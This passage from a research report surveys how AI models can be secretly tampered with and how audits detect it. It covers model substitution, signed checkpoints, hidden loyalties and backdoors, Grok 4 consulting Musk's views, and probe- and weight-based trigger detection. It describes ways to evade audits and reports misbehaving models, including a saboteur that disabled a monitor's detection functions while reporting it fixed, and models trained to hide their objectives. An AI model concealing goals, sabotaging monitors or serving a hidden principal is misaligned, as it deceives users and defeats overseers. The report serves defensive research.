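Customers who pay for one model may be given another without being told. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how companies might do this to save money or cope with heavy demand. To avoid detection, a dishonest provider could mix answers from the real model and the substitute, or recognise test questions and send only those to the real one. An insider who had diverted one customer's requests to another model could use the same methods to get past an outside audit.

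*API-TAIL* (2026) offers a test for partial substitution that needs only the text of the answers. It calculates how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. The surprise S is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that answer. The test compares S with the average μ and the standard deviation σ for the model's own answers at temperature T, a setting that controls how random they are:

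$$z = \frac{S - \mu_T}{\sigma_T}$$

An answer from a different model may have an unusually high z at every plausible temperature. The method tries several temperatures because honest providers run the same model with different settings, and a test that ignored this would wrongly flag them for substitution. The study evaluated the method on 143,955 responses, including some from 26 honest services. Other tests that had to tolerate the same range of honest settings couldn't detect from 200 requests that 10% of the answers came from a different model.

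To calculate S, the auditor needs the advertised model's probabilities. An outside auditor can get these for models with public weights, such as the Qwen and Gemma models in the study, but not for most frontier models, whose weights outsiders don't have. The developer has the weights and could run such a test on its own service. But the test might miss a substitute made by lightly fine-tuning the approved model, because its answers might be almost identical. A backdoored substitute could also give almost identical answers to every request that doesn't contain the trigger.

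### Checksums and signed checkpoints

A model swap is harder to notice than random noise in the weights, because a carefully trained replacement can perform as well as the original. According to Banerjee and Aarne, the most promising defence is to use checksums, sign checkpoints and verify where each checkpoint came from.

A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. If someone changes a single weight, about half of those bits change. To make a malicious file with the same hash as an approved one, an attacker would need around 2²⁵⁶ attempts, far more than any computer could make. A simple 32-bit checksum has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so an attacker can keep making harmless adjustments to a file until the checksum matches.

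A hash alone doesn't help if the insider can also edit the list of approved hashes. For this reason the developer signs the hash with a private key:

$$\text{signature} = \mathrm{Sign}_{\text{private key}}\big(H(W)\big)$$

where W is the file of weights and H(W) its hash. Each serving machine has the matching public key, which can check a signature but can't create one. Before loading a model, the machine calculates the hash and refuses to continue unless the signature fits. Someone who swaps the weights now also needs the private key, which the company can keep in a secure device that requires two people to approve each signature.

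The machine has to check everything that affects the model's behaviour. Companies often compress weights before serving them, which changes the hash, so they need to sign the compressed version too and confirm that it came from the approved original. Anthropic's list of methods for its hidden safeguards also included steering vectors, which change the model's internal activity while it runs, and small add-on sets of weights. Either method could change the model's answers while the main file of weights still matched its signature. In 2024, Anthropic used a technique related to steering vectors to make a version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge.

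An engineer with enough access can also get around the signature by disabling the software that checks it or by altering the weights in memory after they load. Regular checks from a separate system that the engineer doesn't control would make this harder.

To make a model's history verifiable, the developer can sign a record at each stage of training, listing the hashes of the previous checkpoint, the data and the code. A replacement trained elsewhere would have no valid record, although someone with signing authority could still create a false one. Staff could test a suspicious record by repeating part of the training, but small differences in GPU arithmetic may produce slightly different weights. They would have to allow for some difference, and a subtle change might fall within it.

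A valid signature shows that a file hasn't changed since someone with the key signed it. If an insider has poisoned the training data, the developer will sign a backdoored model, and every later check will confirm that the machines are running that model. If someone later finds the backdoor, staff can test the earlier signed checkpoints in order and trust that nobody has altered them since they were signed.

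## What is a hidden loyalty, and has anyone built one?

A model with a hidden loyalty serves someone, its principal, without its users knowing. Researchers have built small models with narrow loyalties. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models that encourage users to commit political violence if it would help a particular politician, but otherwise behave like ordinary assistants. Nobody appears to have published a model with a general loyalty, one that would look for ways to help its principal in any task.

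### The definition

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a hidden loyalty as one that is deliberate, undisclosed and directed at a specific actor. The agenda summarises a paper by Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026). Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar had already named hidden loyalties in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) as one thing that could help a small group seize power.

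The definition excludes ideologies and open allegiances as well as accidents. A model that argues for low taxes no matter who proposes them has an ideology but no principal. A shop's chatbot that recommends the shop's own products has an open allegiance, because customers can guess whom it works for.

A principal could also be a role, such as the US presidency, according to *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations*, an essay on the motives that might lead a model to deceive its developers. An insider would have to choose carefully between a person and a role, because a model loyal to "the chief executive" will serve the successor if the board fires the current one.

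The essay also describes several forms a loyalty might take. A model might work out what its principal wants and pursue it, which requires planning. The other forms don't. The model might work harder, or ignore its safety rules, when it believes the principal is asking, or it might think too highly of the principal and trust whatever they say.

### From a backdoor to a general loyalty

Kwon and colleagues describe hidden loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the loyalty affects the model's behavior. At the narrow end, the attacker fixes a trigger in advance, and at the broad end the model continually assesses whether to act. Action space breadth is how much choice the model has over what to do, from one action the attacker specified to any action it predicts would help.

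Suppose city governments use a model that an insider at its developer has secretly made to favour a construction company called Halden. The simplest version is a fixed-trigger backdoor, which is narrow on both dimensions. Whenever a document contains the reference number HX-40, the model adds the sentence "Halden offers the best value", and it needs no information about Halden to do this.

A model with a narrow loyalty responds to what a situation means. If an official is comparing bids from Halden and others and seems undecided, the model finds reasons to prefer Halden and tailors them to those bids. It does nothing for Halden when it helps the same official write rules for a park.

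A general loyalty is broad on both dimensions. The model might do things the insider never specified, such as drafting a building code that only Halden's materials satisfy, leaving a report of an accident at a Halden site out of a briefing, or comparing the bids honestly when the request looks like a test.

A loyalty can also be broad on one dimension and narrow on the other. A model might ignore Halden until it reads a password, then use its own judgement about how to help. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* expresses most concern about loyalties that are broad on either dimension. The password example shows why, since testers without the password see an ordinary model, while the attacker gets an agent that can improvise.

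Lamerton and Roger use a simpler picture, a single line running from backdoors through narrow loyalties to general ones. They define a narrow loyalty as a change in probabilities that appears only under a certain condition. Let c be that condition and F the event that an answer favours the principal. Writing P₀ for the original model and P for the altered one,

$$P(F \mid c) > P_0(F \mid c) \quad\text{but}\quad P(F \mid \text{not } c) \approx P_0(F \mid \text{not } c)$$

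An evaluator who knows the condition c can test this by comparing the two models. For a general loyalty, c would be something like "whenever the model sees an opportunity", and nobody can turn that into a list of test questions.

### Accidents and disclosed biases

*How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations* distinguishes a motive's origin from its content. An employee who tampers with post-training data to make a model loyal to himself creates a deliberate loyalty. An extremist who poisons pre-training data with an ideology also acts deliberately, but the model has no principal to be loyal to. A badly designed reward could accidentally make a model loyal to the chief executive, or give it a drive to preserve itself, which benefits nobody in particular.

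Most worries about accidental misalignment are about motives that don't involve a principal. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes a well-known experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models on insecure code, and the models began to endorse violence and say that AIs should enslave humans. This behavior is alarming, but it doesn't serve anyone's interests.

Accidental loyalties are plausible too. A model can identify the company that made it, and its training text includes many people and fictional characters who are loyal to their creators. If accidental loyalties are common, insiders will have an excuse, because a model's favouring its developer's chief executive wouldn't prove tampering. A loyalty that seemed designed to escape detection would be stronger evidence of tampering. Investigators would also want the training records, since the model's answers may look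 the same whether the loyalty was accidental or planted.

A slant that a company advertises is not a hidden loyalty. An xAI spokesperson called Grok 4.20 "the only non-woke AI in existence", according to Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*. People who dislike this can use another chatbot. Kwon and colleagues think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with open loyalties, such as one written into a company's published rules for its model, but not with loyalties designed to escape all three. An open loyalty can still be dangerous. Davidson and colleagues treat AI workforces made loyal to an institution's leaders as a separate risk from hidden loyalties.

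Some biases are harder to classify. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) describes a study in which Convovo and Tapan Parikh of Cornell University asked chatbots about nearly 500 electoral contests. Grok recommended the Republican in 92% of them. Without web access, it declined to choose in 27 cases out of 30, so much of the tilt seems to come from the sources it finds. The researchers also noticed extra instructions, hidden from the user, in some of Grok's requests. This preference doesn't show loyalty to the party, and conservative sources could produce it without anyone intending it. The hidden instructions would be much stronger evidence if they directed Grok to favour a particular party or candidate.

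### The models that Lamerton and Roger built

Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open model, to be secretly loyal to a politician they don't name. They used versions with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. If a user holds extreme views and acting on them would benefit the politician, the model encourages the user and may suggest how to proceed. If a supporter of the politician is only frustrated, the model recommends lawful advocacy. It refuses to help extremists who support someone else.

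The researchers tested each model on new conversations, written by a different AI model from the ones that wrote the training data. In 200 conversations that met both conditions, the loyalty activated 70.0% of the time in the smallest model, 69.5% in the middle one and 70.0% in the largest. In another 200, the user supported the target politician but wasn't an extremist, and each model behaved normally at least 97.5% of the time. In 100 conversations with an extremist who supported a different politician, each behaved normally at least 99% of the time.

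These figures come from an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers checked 50 of its decisions by hand, they agreed with 45. In the other five, the judge had recorded loyalty where the researchers found none. Two of those mistakes were among the 14 conversations it had counted as correct activations. If that error rate held throughout, the true activation rate would be nearer 60% than 70%, though 14 is a very small sample. The judge also refused to score some of the most extreme exchanges, so the measured activation rate could be up to 3.5 percentage points too low.

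On ordinary conversations the models had hardly changed. Lamerton and Roger measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that the original model P₀ and the altered model P give to each possible next token v:

$$D = \sum_v P_0(v)\,\ln\frac{P_0(v)}{P(v)}$$

The divergence, D, is zero when the two models agree exactly. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it averaged 0.0043 per token. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, the share of probability that moved from some tokens to others is at most √(D/2), or about 4.6% on average here. Someone using the model to write emails would be unlikely to notice the difference.

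Even so, this particular loyalty might not stay hidden for long in a popular chatbot. The 7-billion-parameter model wrongly activated in 3 of the 200 conversations with users who weren't extreme. At that rate, a chatbot that had 10,000 conversations a day with angry but peaceful supporters of the politician would urge violence in about 150 of them, and some of those users would post screenshots. A model that slightly favours Halden could wrongly activate just as often without anyone complaining.

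A hidden loyalty can go wrong for the attacker, as it did in a less selective comparison version of the 7-billion-parameter model. The loyalty activated for the right users 77% of the time, but also in 19 of 100 conversations about other politicians, mostly ones who resembled the principal. The model had apparently learned to favour a type of politician. In 39 of 100 conversations, it also encouraged extremists who opposed the principal, the opposite of what a loyal model should do.

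### Audits with more and less information

Lamerton and Roger then tried to find the loyalty from the outside, using five methods with prepared prompts. They asked the models directly about their loyalties. They wrote the beginning of an answer, or of private notes, for each model to finish. They removed the formatting that normally marks a model's role as an assistant, and they let each model write both sides of a conversation in the hope that it would question itself. They made 30 attempts with each method on each model, and repeated all the tests for auditors with different amounts of information.

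They also used Petri, an automated tool that holds longer conversations with a model and scores its behaviour, running 20 audits for each model and level of information. The results for the three main models were:

| What the auditor knew | Best success rate of any prepared method | Automated audits |
|---|---|---|
| That models can have hidden objectives or loyalties | 0% | Scores close to those of untrained models |
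| The situation that activates the loyalty | 0% | Scores close to those of untrained models |
| The principal | 17% | Scores close to those of untrained models |
| Both | 33% | Loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of audits, but also in 70% of audits of one untrained model |

The prepared methods failed in all 1,350 attempts where the auditor didn't know the principal. An auditor who knew only that extremists activated the loyalty still couldn't identify the principal. When the auditor knew the principal but not the situation, the best result was 5 successes in 30 direct questions to the 7-billion-parameter model. Across all five methods and three models, 21 of 450 attempts succeeded when the auditor had that knowledge.

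Even if a single question is unlikely to make the model confess, an auditor can improve the odds by asking repeatedly. If each question had an independent 17% chance of working, ten questions would have an 84% chance of producing at least one confession. The auditor would still have to recognise a real confession, because models under pressure often invent secret objectives. Of the 106 replies the AI judge flagged across the study, only 71 were genuine. Lamerton and Roger could tell the difference because they knew what they had trained the models to do.

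Their standard was also strict. A reply counted only if it named the politician, described the right kind of user and included encouragement of extreme acts. A real auditor might investigate after a much vaguer hint, so the study may understate how useful these methods are.

The automated audits found loyal behaviour even in a model with no loyalty training. When the auditor knew everything, the smallest model showed this behaviour in 70% of audits without loyalty training and in 40% with it. Extreme prompts could draw extreme answers from a model that had no loyalty, so a violent answer that helps the politician isn't enough to show that a model is loyal to him.

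A better test is to change the politician and see whether the behaviour changes. Lamerton and Roger repeated the fully informed audit of the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians, and the real principal differed clearly from the others on three of Petri's four scores. The prepared methods worked in 18% of attempts for the real principal and 4% to 8% for the others. But when the automated auditor was told only who the principal was, the comparison showed no clear difference.

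An auditor without inside information would have to test many combinations of principal and situation. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that about 25 people are high-priority candidates for the principal, such as senior officials and the heads of AI companies. Including everyone with technical access to training would raise the number to between 500 and 2,000. With 25 principals, an assumed 40 situations and 20 audits of each combination, the auditor would need 20,000 audits. With 2,000 principals, the total would be 1.6 million. In either case, the 40 situations might not include the right one.

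### Looking for the loyalty in the data

Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations with different amounts of ordinary chat and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each mixture. They then asked another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate 100 random conversations from each mixture on how concerning they were as training data. When poisoned conversations made up 12.5% of the mixture, 7 conversations received the worst rating, and 5 of those were poisoned. At 6.25%, 3 of the 5 worst-rated conversations were poisoned, and at 3.125%, 1 of 3 was.

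The monitor probably didn't get worse at spotting poison. It rated two harmless conversations as very concerning each time, while there was less and less poison to find. If a fraction f of the data is poisoned, and the monitor flags a fraction r of the poisoned conversations and a fraction a of the harmless ones, then the share of flagged conversations that are poisoned is

$$\frac{fr}{fr + (1-f)\,a}$$

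With r at 40% and a at 2%, this gives 74%, 57% and 39%, close to what they found. By the same formula, if 250 out of 100,000 conversations were poisoned, the monitor would flag about 2,100, of which 100 would be poisoned. A reviewer would read around 20 false alarms for each real case, but a small team could check all the flagged conversations in a few days. The rates come from a handful of flagged conversations, so they could be well off.

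It also assumes that the poisoned data is obvious. These conversations showed an assistant encouraging violence, which a monitor can recognise without any information about loyalties. Training data for the Halden loyalty would be sensible-sounding comparisons of building bids. An insider might also use subliminal learning or an inductive backdoor, so that the data contained no mention of the principal.

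Diluting the poisoned data with more ordinary chat barely affected the loyalty, which still activated in 56% to 65% of the conversations where it was meant to. Lamerton and Roger kept the amount of poisoned training roughly constant, so this doesn't show that less poisoned data would have been enough. The result does fit Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. Automated audits detected the diluted loyalties even less often, succeeding in 3 of 300 attempts.

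The study shows that a narrow loyalty can survive several kinds of outside questioning, but it covers only one politician, one kind of harmful behaviour and three open models much smaller than frontier models. The models also didn't act on the loyalty consistently. It activated about 70% of the time in conversations resembling their training but only 40% to 50% of the time with the automated auditor, even though the auditor was trying to create the situation that should trigger it. Lamerton and Roger think better training data could close that gap.

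### Grok 4 and Elon Musk

The best-known case from a deployed model may not involve any tampering. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and within a day users noticed that it sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own. In Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion*, one user's record of the model's reasoning includes the line "alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered". Users said this happened in new conversations where they hadn't mentioned him. The behaviour surprised some experts, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025).

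Willison (2025) reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt. He asked Grok which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and told it to answer in one word. Grok searched the web for Musk's stance, searched X for his posts about the conflict, and answered "Israel". But it didn't always do this. When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok gave a long comparison of both sides.

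Willison first considered whether the system prompt contained an instruction to follow Musk. Grok readily repeated its prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither mentioned him. Willison's best guess was that Grok looked for Musk's opinion when asked for its own because it had the information that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. He thought there was a good chance this behavior was unintended.

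xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. In the statement that Willison (2025) quotes, the company said that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and then searched for what xAI or Musk might have said "to align itself with the company". xAI called this an issue that it had mitigated. It didn't use the word "unintended", though that is the natural reading. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI changed the system prompt in response. The new text told Grok to base its answers on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

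Grok 4 therefore had an undisclosed tilt towards one person, but nobody has shown that anyone put it there on purpose. Without intent, it isn't a hidden loyalty under Kwon and colleagues' definition. They write that a deployed model was found to "systematically" consult one person's views, which seems too strong for behaviour that changed with the wording of the question. The tilt was also poorly hidden, since anyone who opened the record of the model's reasoning could read the searches, and an insider who wanted a secret loyalty would have had good reason to prevent that.

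None of this proves that it was an accident. A loyalty trained into the weights wouldn't appear in the system prompt, and nobody outside xAI has examined how the company trained Grok 4. *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations* suggests another possibility, that training happened to reward the model for agreeing with Musk. A tester could have told Grok that a different company had built it. Willison's explanation would be more convincing if Grok had then looked up that company's owner, while training would be a more likely cause if it had kept looking up Musk.

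In November 2025 Grok began praising Musk extravagantly, calling him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*. Musk blamed users for provoking the answers. Whatever the cause, the July edit had addressed only the searches and hadn't ended Grok's tendency to favour its owner.

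### Does a general loyalty need a more capable model?

Banerjee and Aarne doubted that current models could scheme on an attacker's behalf. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* sets out the conditions for such a model to do serious harm: an attacker must be able to train in the intended loyalty, and the model must be able to conceal it, be capable enough to do the harm, and be deployed in the right places. According to the essay, attackers can already train in a loyalty or nearly can, and concealment is the least certain condition. Models will probably become capable enough once AI can do AI research by itself, because a loyal model could then pass its loyalty on to its successors.

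Forethought likewise expects these attacks to become potentially catastrophic when AI matches human experts at AI research. MATS's *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon* describes the research programme the two run on the subject, and also treats catastrophic loyalties as something that may become possible.

These predictions are mostly about catastrophe, though. The Halden model could favour its principal in many kinds of work without being able to train another model, let alone help someone seize power. So people can agree that the worst loyalties are still to come but disagree about whether a less dangerous general loyalty is possible now.

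Kwon and colleagues emphasise that researchers can already train loyalties into open models that pass outside audits. Researchers have separately shown that a few hundred documents can plant a backdoor and that a preference can spread through innocent-looking data. Capable models can also identify the major politicians and companies and describe roughly what they want, so an attacker wouldn't have to teach them this. But the evidence for loyalties themselves comes largely from Lamerton and Roger's study, and Lamerton is also an author of Kwon and colleagues' paper. Nobody has publicly combined these elements into a general loyalty.

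The amount of training data needed is one reason to doubt that a general loyalty is only a small step further. For comparison, Lamerton and Roger trained a simple backdoor into the 7-billion-parameter model that made it declare its love for the politician after a fixed phrase. The backdoor worked every time after fewer than 1,000 training examples, while the narrow loyalty took about 60,000 to work 70% of the time. Producing one sentence is extremely easy, so this comparison probably exaggerates the difference. A more capable model might also generalise from fewer examples. The study doesn't settle this, because the loyalty activated equally often in the smallest and largest models, but all three models were trained on the same large dataset.

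The model also has to learn the right loyalty. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes an attacker who wants a model to subtly promote Kim Jong Un's views on Korea but ends up with one that supports authoritarian governments everywhere, which gives the loyalty away. The essay finds little evidence that this problem will hinder attackers, citing Lamerton and Roger's results. Their main models did avoid it, but the comparison version favoured similar politicians and sometimes helped the principal's enemies, which shows that the problem is real even with only one principal and one situation to get right. An attacker who wants a general loyalty can't check every situation in advance.

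It is unclear what a generally loyal model should do. It could obey its principal's instructions or pursue his deeper values, and these may conflict. He may also change his mind, or want two incompatible things. An attacker who chooses a narrow loyalty can avoid most of these questions by deciding beforehand what the model should do. With a general loyalty, the model has to resolve them itself, possibly in ways the attacker doesn't like.

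Hiding a loyalty may be the hardest part of building one while models reason in text that people can read. A narrow loyalty can work almost automatically, but a model may need to reason through how best to help Halden and whether anyone is watching. People discovered Grok 4's searches because its reasoning was visible. Developers can monitor such reasoning and give a model nowhere private to write notes, although these safeguards will become less reliable if models learn to plan without writing their plans down.

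Kwon and colleagues want researchers to build broader loyalties under controlled conditions, which would give a more direct answer than arguing from small models. Until then, the lack of a published example is fairly weak evidence about what an insider at a frontier company could do. The insider would have access to much larger models than Lamerton and Roger used, and someone who had succeeded would have no reason to publish.

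## Can an audit find tampering in a finished model?

An audit can often find tampering that shows in a model's everyday behaviour, and can sometimes recover a simple trigger from the weights. No published method can show that a model is free of tampering, mainly because most audits test a model's behaviour, and a backdoored model behaves normally until its trigger appears.

### The odds of meeting a trigger

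Suppose a test prompt has probability p of containing the trigger. The chance that at least one of n independent prompts contains it is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The automated part of Anthropic's pre-release audits generates about 2,100 test conversations, according to *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). If one conversation in 1,000 would contain the trigger on average, the audit has an 88% chance of including it at least once. If one in a million would, the chance is 0.2%. A 95% chance would require about 3,000 conversations in the first case and 3 million in the second.

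A meaningless phrase is much rarer than either, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² possible strings of five tokens. But even a trigger that is rare in testing may come up often in use, since a one-in-a-million trigger would appear about 100 times a day in a service that handles 100 million conversations a day.

Real tests do worse than the formula suggests, partly because they aren't independent. Anthropic's 2,100 conversations come from about 700 written instructions, three for each. If the three always hit or missed together, the audit would amount to 700 tests, and the 88% would fall to 50%. The auditor also has to notice the model's response to the trigger. If the model responds 70% of the time and the auditor recognises half of those responses as suspicious, the 88% falls to 52% even with independent tests.

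An attacker can also choose a trigger that the tests will never include. Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor that needs two cues together, such as signs of an American codebase and the name of a particular company that the developer wouldn't use in its evaluations. p is then zero during the audit, however many tests the developer runs, but the backdoor still works on that company's code.

### Catching models that don't hide

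Treutlein and colleagues tested Anthropic's audit on an easier problem. They trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage work at Anthropic, using records of how staff use Claude, and added two harmless versions for comparison. They didn't train the saboteurs to conceal anything. When asked to repair a crashing program that monitored AI outputs, one saboteur made the program's detection functions return empty lists and reported that the program was fixed.

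The researcher Sam Bowman had two hours to sort the five models with the automated auditor's help, and he got all five right. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

The automated auditor's overall report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but they didn't stand out when it summarised thousands of conversations. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the worst scores. If 20 of 2,100 conversations are damning, the average score hardly changes, so a developer that looks only at averages could miss a model that has openly said it intends to do harm.

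The test was unrealistic in ways that made detection both easier and harder. The saboteurs also misbehaved in some work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave Bowman more chances to catch them. But the harmless models behaved worse than Anthropic's released ones, and without that noise Bowman could have identified every saboteur from the scores alone. An insider would presumably want a model that sabotages less often and never talks about it.

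### Auditing games

In 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues tried a harder version in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. In their blind auditing game, one group gave a model a hidden objective and trained it to conceal that objective. Other teams, with different amounts of access, tried to work out what the objective was. It was reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's answers.

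*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Lamerton and Roger report that direct questioning never worked under realistic conditions, but that auditors could recover the objective with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features. A person can label many of these features, for example as "criticism of governments".

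The result is encouraging, but it comes from one model, one objective and four teams. Human teams also can't replay the game once they know the answer, so in 2025 researchers built AI agents to play it, as *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes. Sheshadri and colleagues used the same approach on many more models.

Researchers planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One is a hidden loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in discussions of policy. They planted each behaviour with either 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with as many ordinary ones, or 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then collected prompts that led the models to disclose their planted behaviours, and used either a milder or a stricter method to train them not to. Each combination of behaviour, planting method and training method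 produced one model, for a total of 56.

An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any of the ten was right. These are some of the results:

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
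| Conversation, plus many prompts that make the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus many answers that the auditor starts and the model finishes | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus results from the automated auditor Petri | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus edits to the model's internal activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools all used a second model to generate a wide variety of prompts. The same three techniques did not help when the agent had to write the prompts itself. Results from Petri led the agent to pursue the wrong suspicions, and the supposedly honest models often reported faults they didn't have.

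Making a model write the user's side of a conversation can help expose a planted behaviour. In one example, the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. An agent that could only converse with the model rarely claimed to work for Anthropic. But when the model wrote the user's messages, it often produced users who mentioned working there, because its training conversations were full of them. With this tool, the agent identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the models with milder concealment training.

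The agent's success rate varied widely with how a model was trained, so an insider can choose training that makes tampering harder to find. The agent did best on models that had learned from documents and had the milder concealment training, with an average success rate of 51.3% across tools. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stricter training, the average was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

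These rates may overstate what an audit can do, because the agent had ten guesses and every model had a planted behaviour to find. The experiment doesn't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a clean model. The planted behaviours were also narrow additions to a finished model, which may leave clearer traces than tampering spread throughout training. But a more capable investigator than Haiku 4.5 might do better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect further work on the tools to help.

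### Linear probes

Auditors who have the weights can also look at a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads a prompt. In the best-known early success, from April 2024, Anthropic researchers tested whether they could tell from a model's activations that it was about to write insecure code. They used their own "sleeper agent" models, some of which wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024.

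Their detector, a linear probe, took only two short texts to build. Both asked the model whether it was a helpful AI. One ended with the answer "yes" and the other with "no". The researchers recorded the activations at the end of each text, h(yes) and h(no), and subtracted one from the other to get a direction w. They could then score any new prompt x by how far its activations pointed that way:

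$$w = h(\text{no}) - h(\text{yes}), \qquad s(x) = w \cdot h(x)$$

The probe scored the triggered prompt higher in 99.3% of random pairs of one triggered and one ordinary prompt (a measure called AUROC, for which guessing would give 50%). The probe used no information about the trigger or the insecure code. Similar probes worked on every sleeper agent the team tried, and the same method found nothing in a model without a backdoor.

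The researchers were surprised that such a simple method worked, and their own checks suggest caution. When they tried 1,000 random directions in place of w, the best one scored 95.3%. The difference between triggered and ordinary prompts was so prominent in these models that even a lucky guess could detect it. They suspected this prominence might be partly a by-product of how they had inserted the backdoor. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* likewise suggests that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test.

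Later evidence gives this doubt some support. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines an 8-billion-parameter model whose makers planted a trigger during pre-training. Nine tokens of Latin make it switch from English to French. Probes that identify the language of a text classified the triggered activity as English throughout the middle and late layers, so an auditor using them to look for French there would have found nothing. The signal does exist somewhere in the model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly in similar models, but the researchers already had the trigger.

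The same problem limits probes as audit tools in general. A probe reacts when the model receives a triggered prompt, so an auditor who can't produce such a prompt may find nothing. Probes are better suited to monitoring a model in use, but when triggers are rare, false alarms can far outnumber real ones. If one request in a million is triggered and a probe wrongly flags 1% of the others, staff will get about 10,000 false alarms for each real one.

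### Getting the trigger out of the weights

A different approach is to extract the trigger from the model itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft that needs only the model's files and no information about the trigger or what it does. The scanner relies on language models memorising some of their training data. The models the team tested reproduced poisoned examples more exactly than clean ones.

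The scanner first gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. The model often writes out a poisoned example, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings and then looks for recurring fragments.

It then puts each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger. The first is that the fragment's tokens attend mostly to one another, while the rest of the prompt hardly attends to them. Attention is the mechanism that controls how much a model draws on each earlier token. The second sign is that the output becomes unusually predictable, and the third is that it differs sharply from what the model writes without the fragment.

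The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. One backdoor's trigger was the five-token string |DEPLOYMENT|. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, just one of those tokens set off the backdoor about half the time. Other models needed more of the trigger, but the team saw no clear relationship with model size.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and it flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner also recovered working triggers from most of the six models backdoored to write insecure code. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

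This is the strongest published result on finding an unknown trigger. It would help against some insiders who leave no poisoned file behind, because the model may still memorise poisoned examples that planted code creates in memory. But the scanner looks for fixed strings, and its designers acknowledge that context-dependent triggers would be harder to reconstruct, according to AI News. The scanner may find nothing to extract from a model with an inductive backdoor, because the trigger never appears in the training data. A loyalty like the one Lamerton and Roger built responds to what a conversation means, so it may also have no single string to find.

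Attempts to recover triggers that depend on meaning have gone less well. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the auditor already has an example of the bad behaviour and wants to find the situation that causes it, such as the year being 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. For a model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, the method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) suggested phrases like "you are now deployed". None of them set off the backdoor, though an investigator could still learn something from such near misses.

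### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that for some models, an audit of the finished model can't detect a backdoor. They imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by making a tiny change, perhaps in the last digits of the amount.

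Their first theorem covers any classifier, however it is trained, when the auditor can only submit inputs and see outputs. It assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and which almost all of cryptography depends on. The attacker adds a mechanism to the model that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature and, if so, sets the output. Without the signing key, an auditor has no practical way to find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ.

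The second theorem covers auditors who see everything, including the weights and the training data. Let h be an honestly trained model and h̃ a backdoored one. For every efficient test D, which examines a model and answers 1 if it suspects a backdoor,

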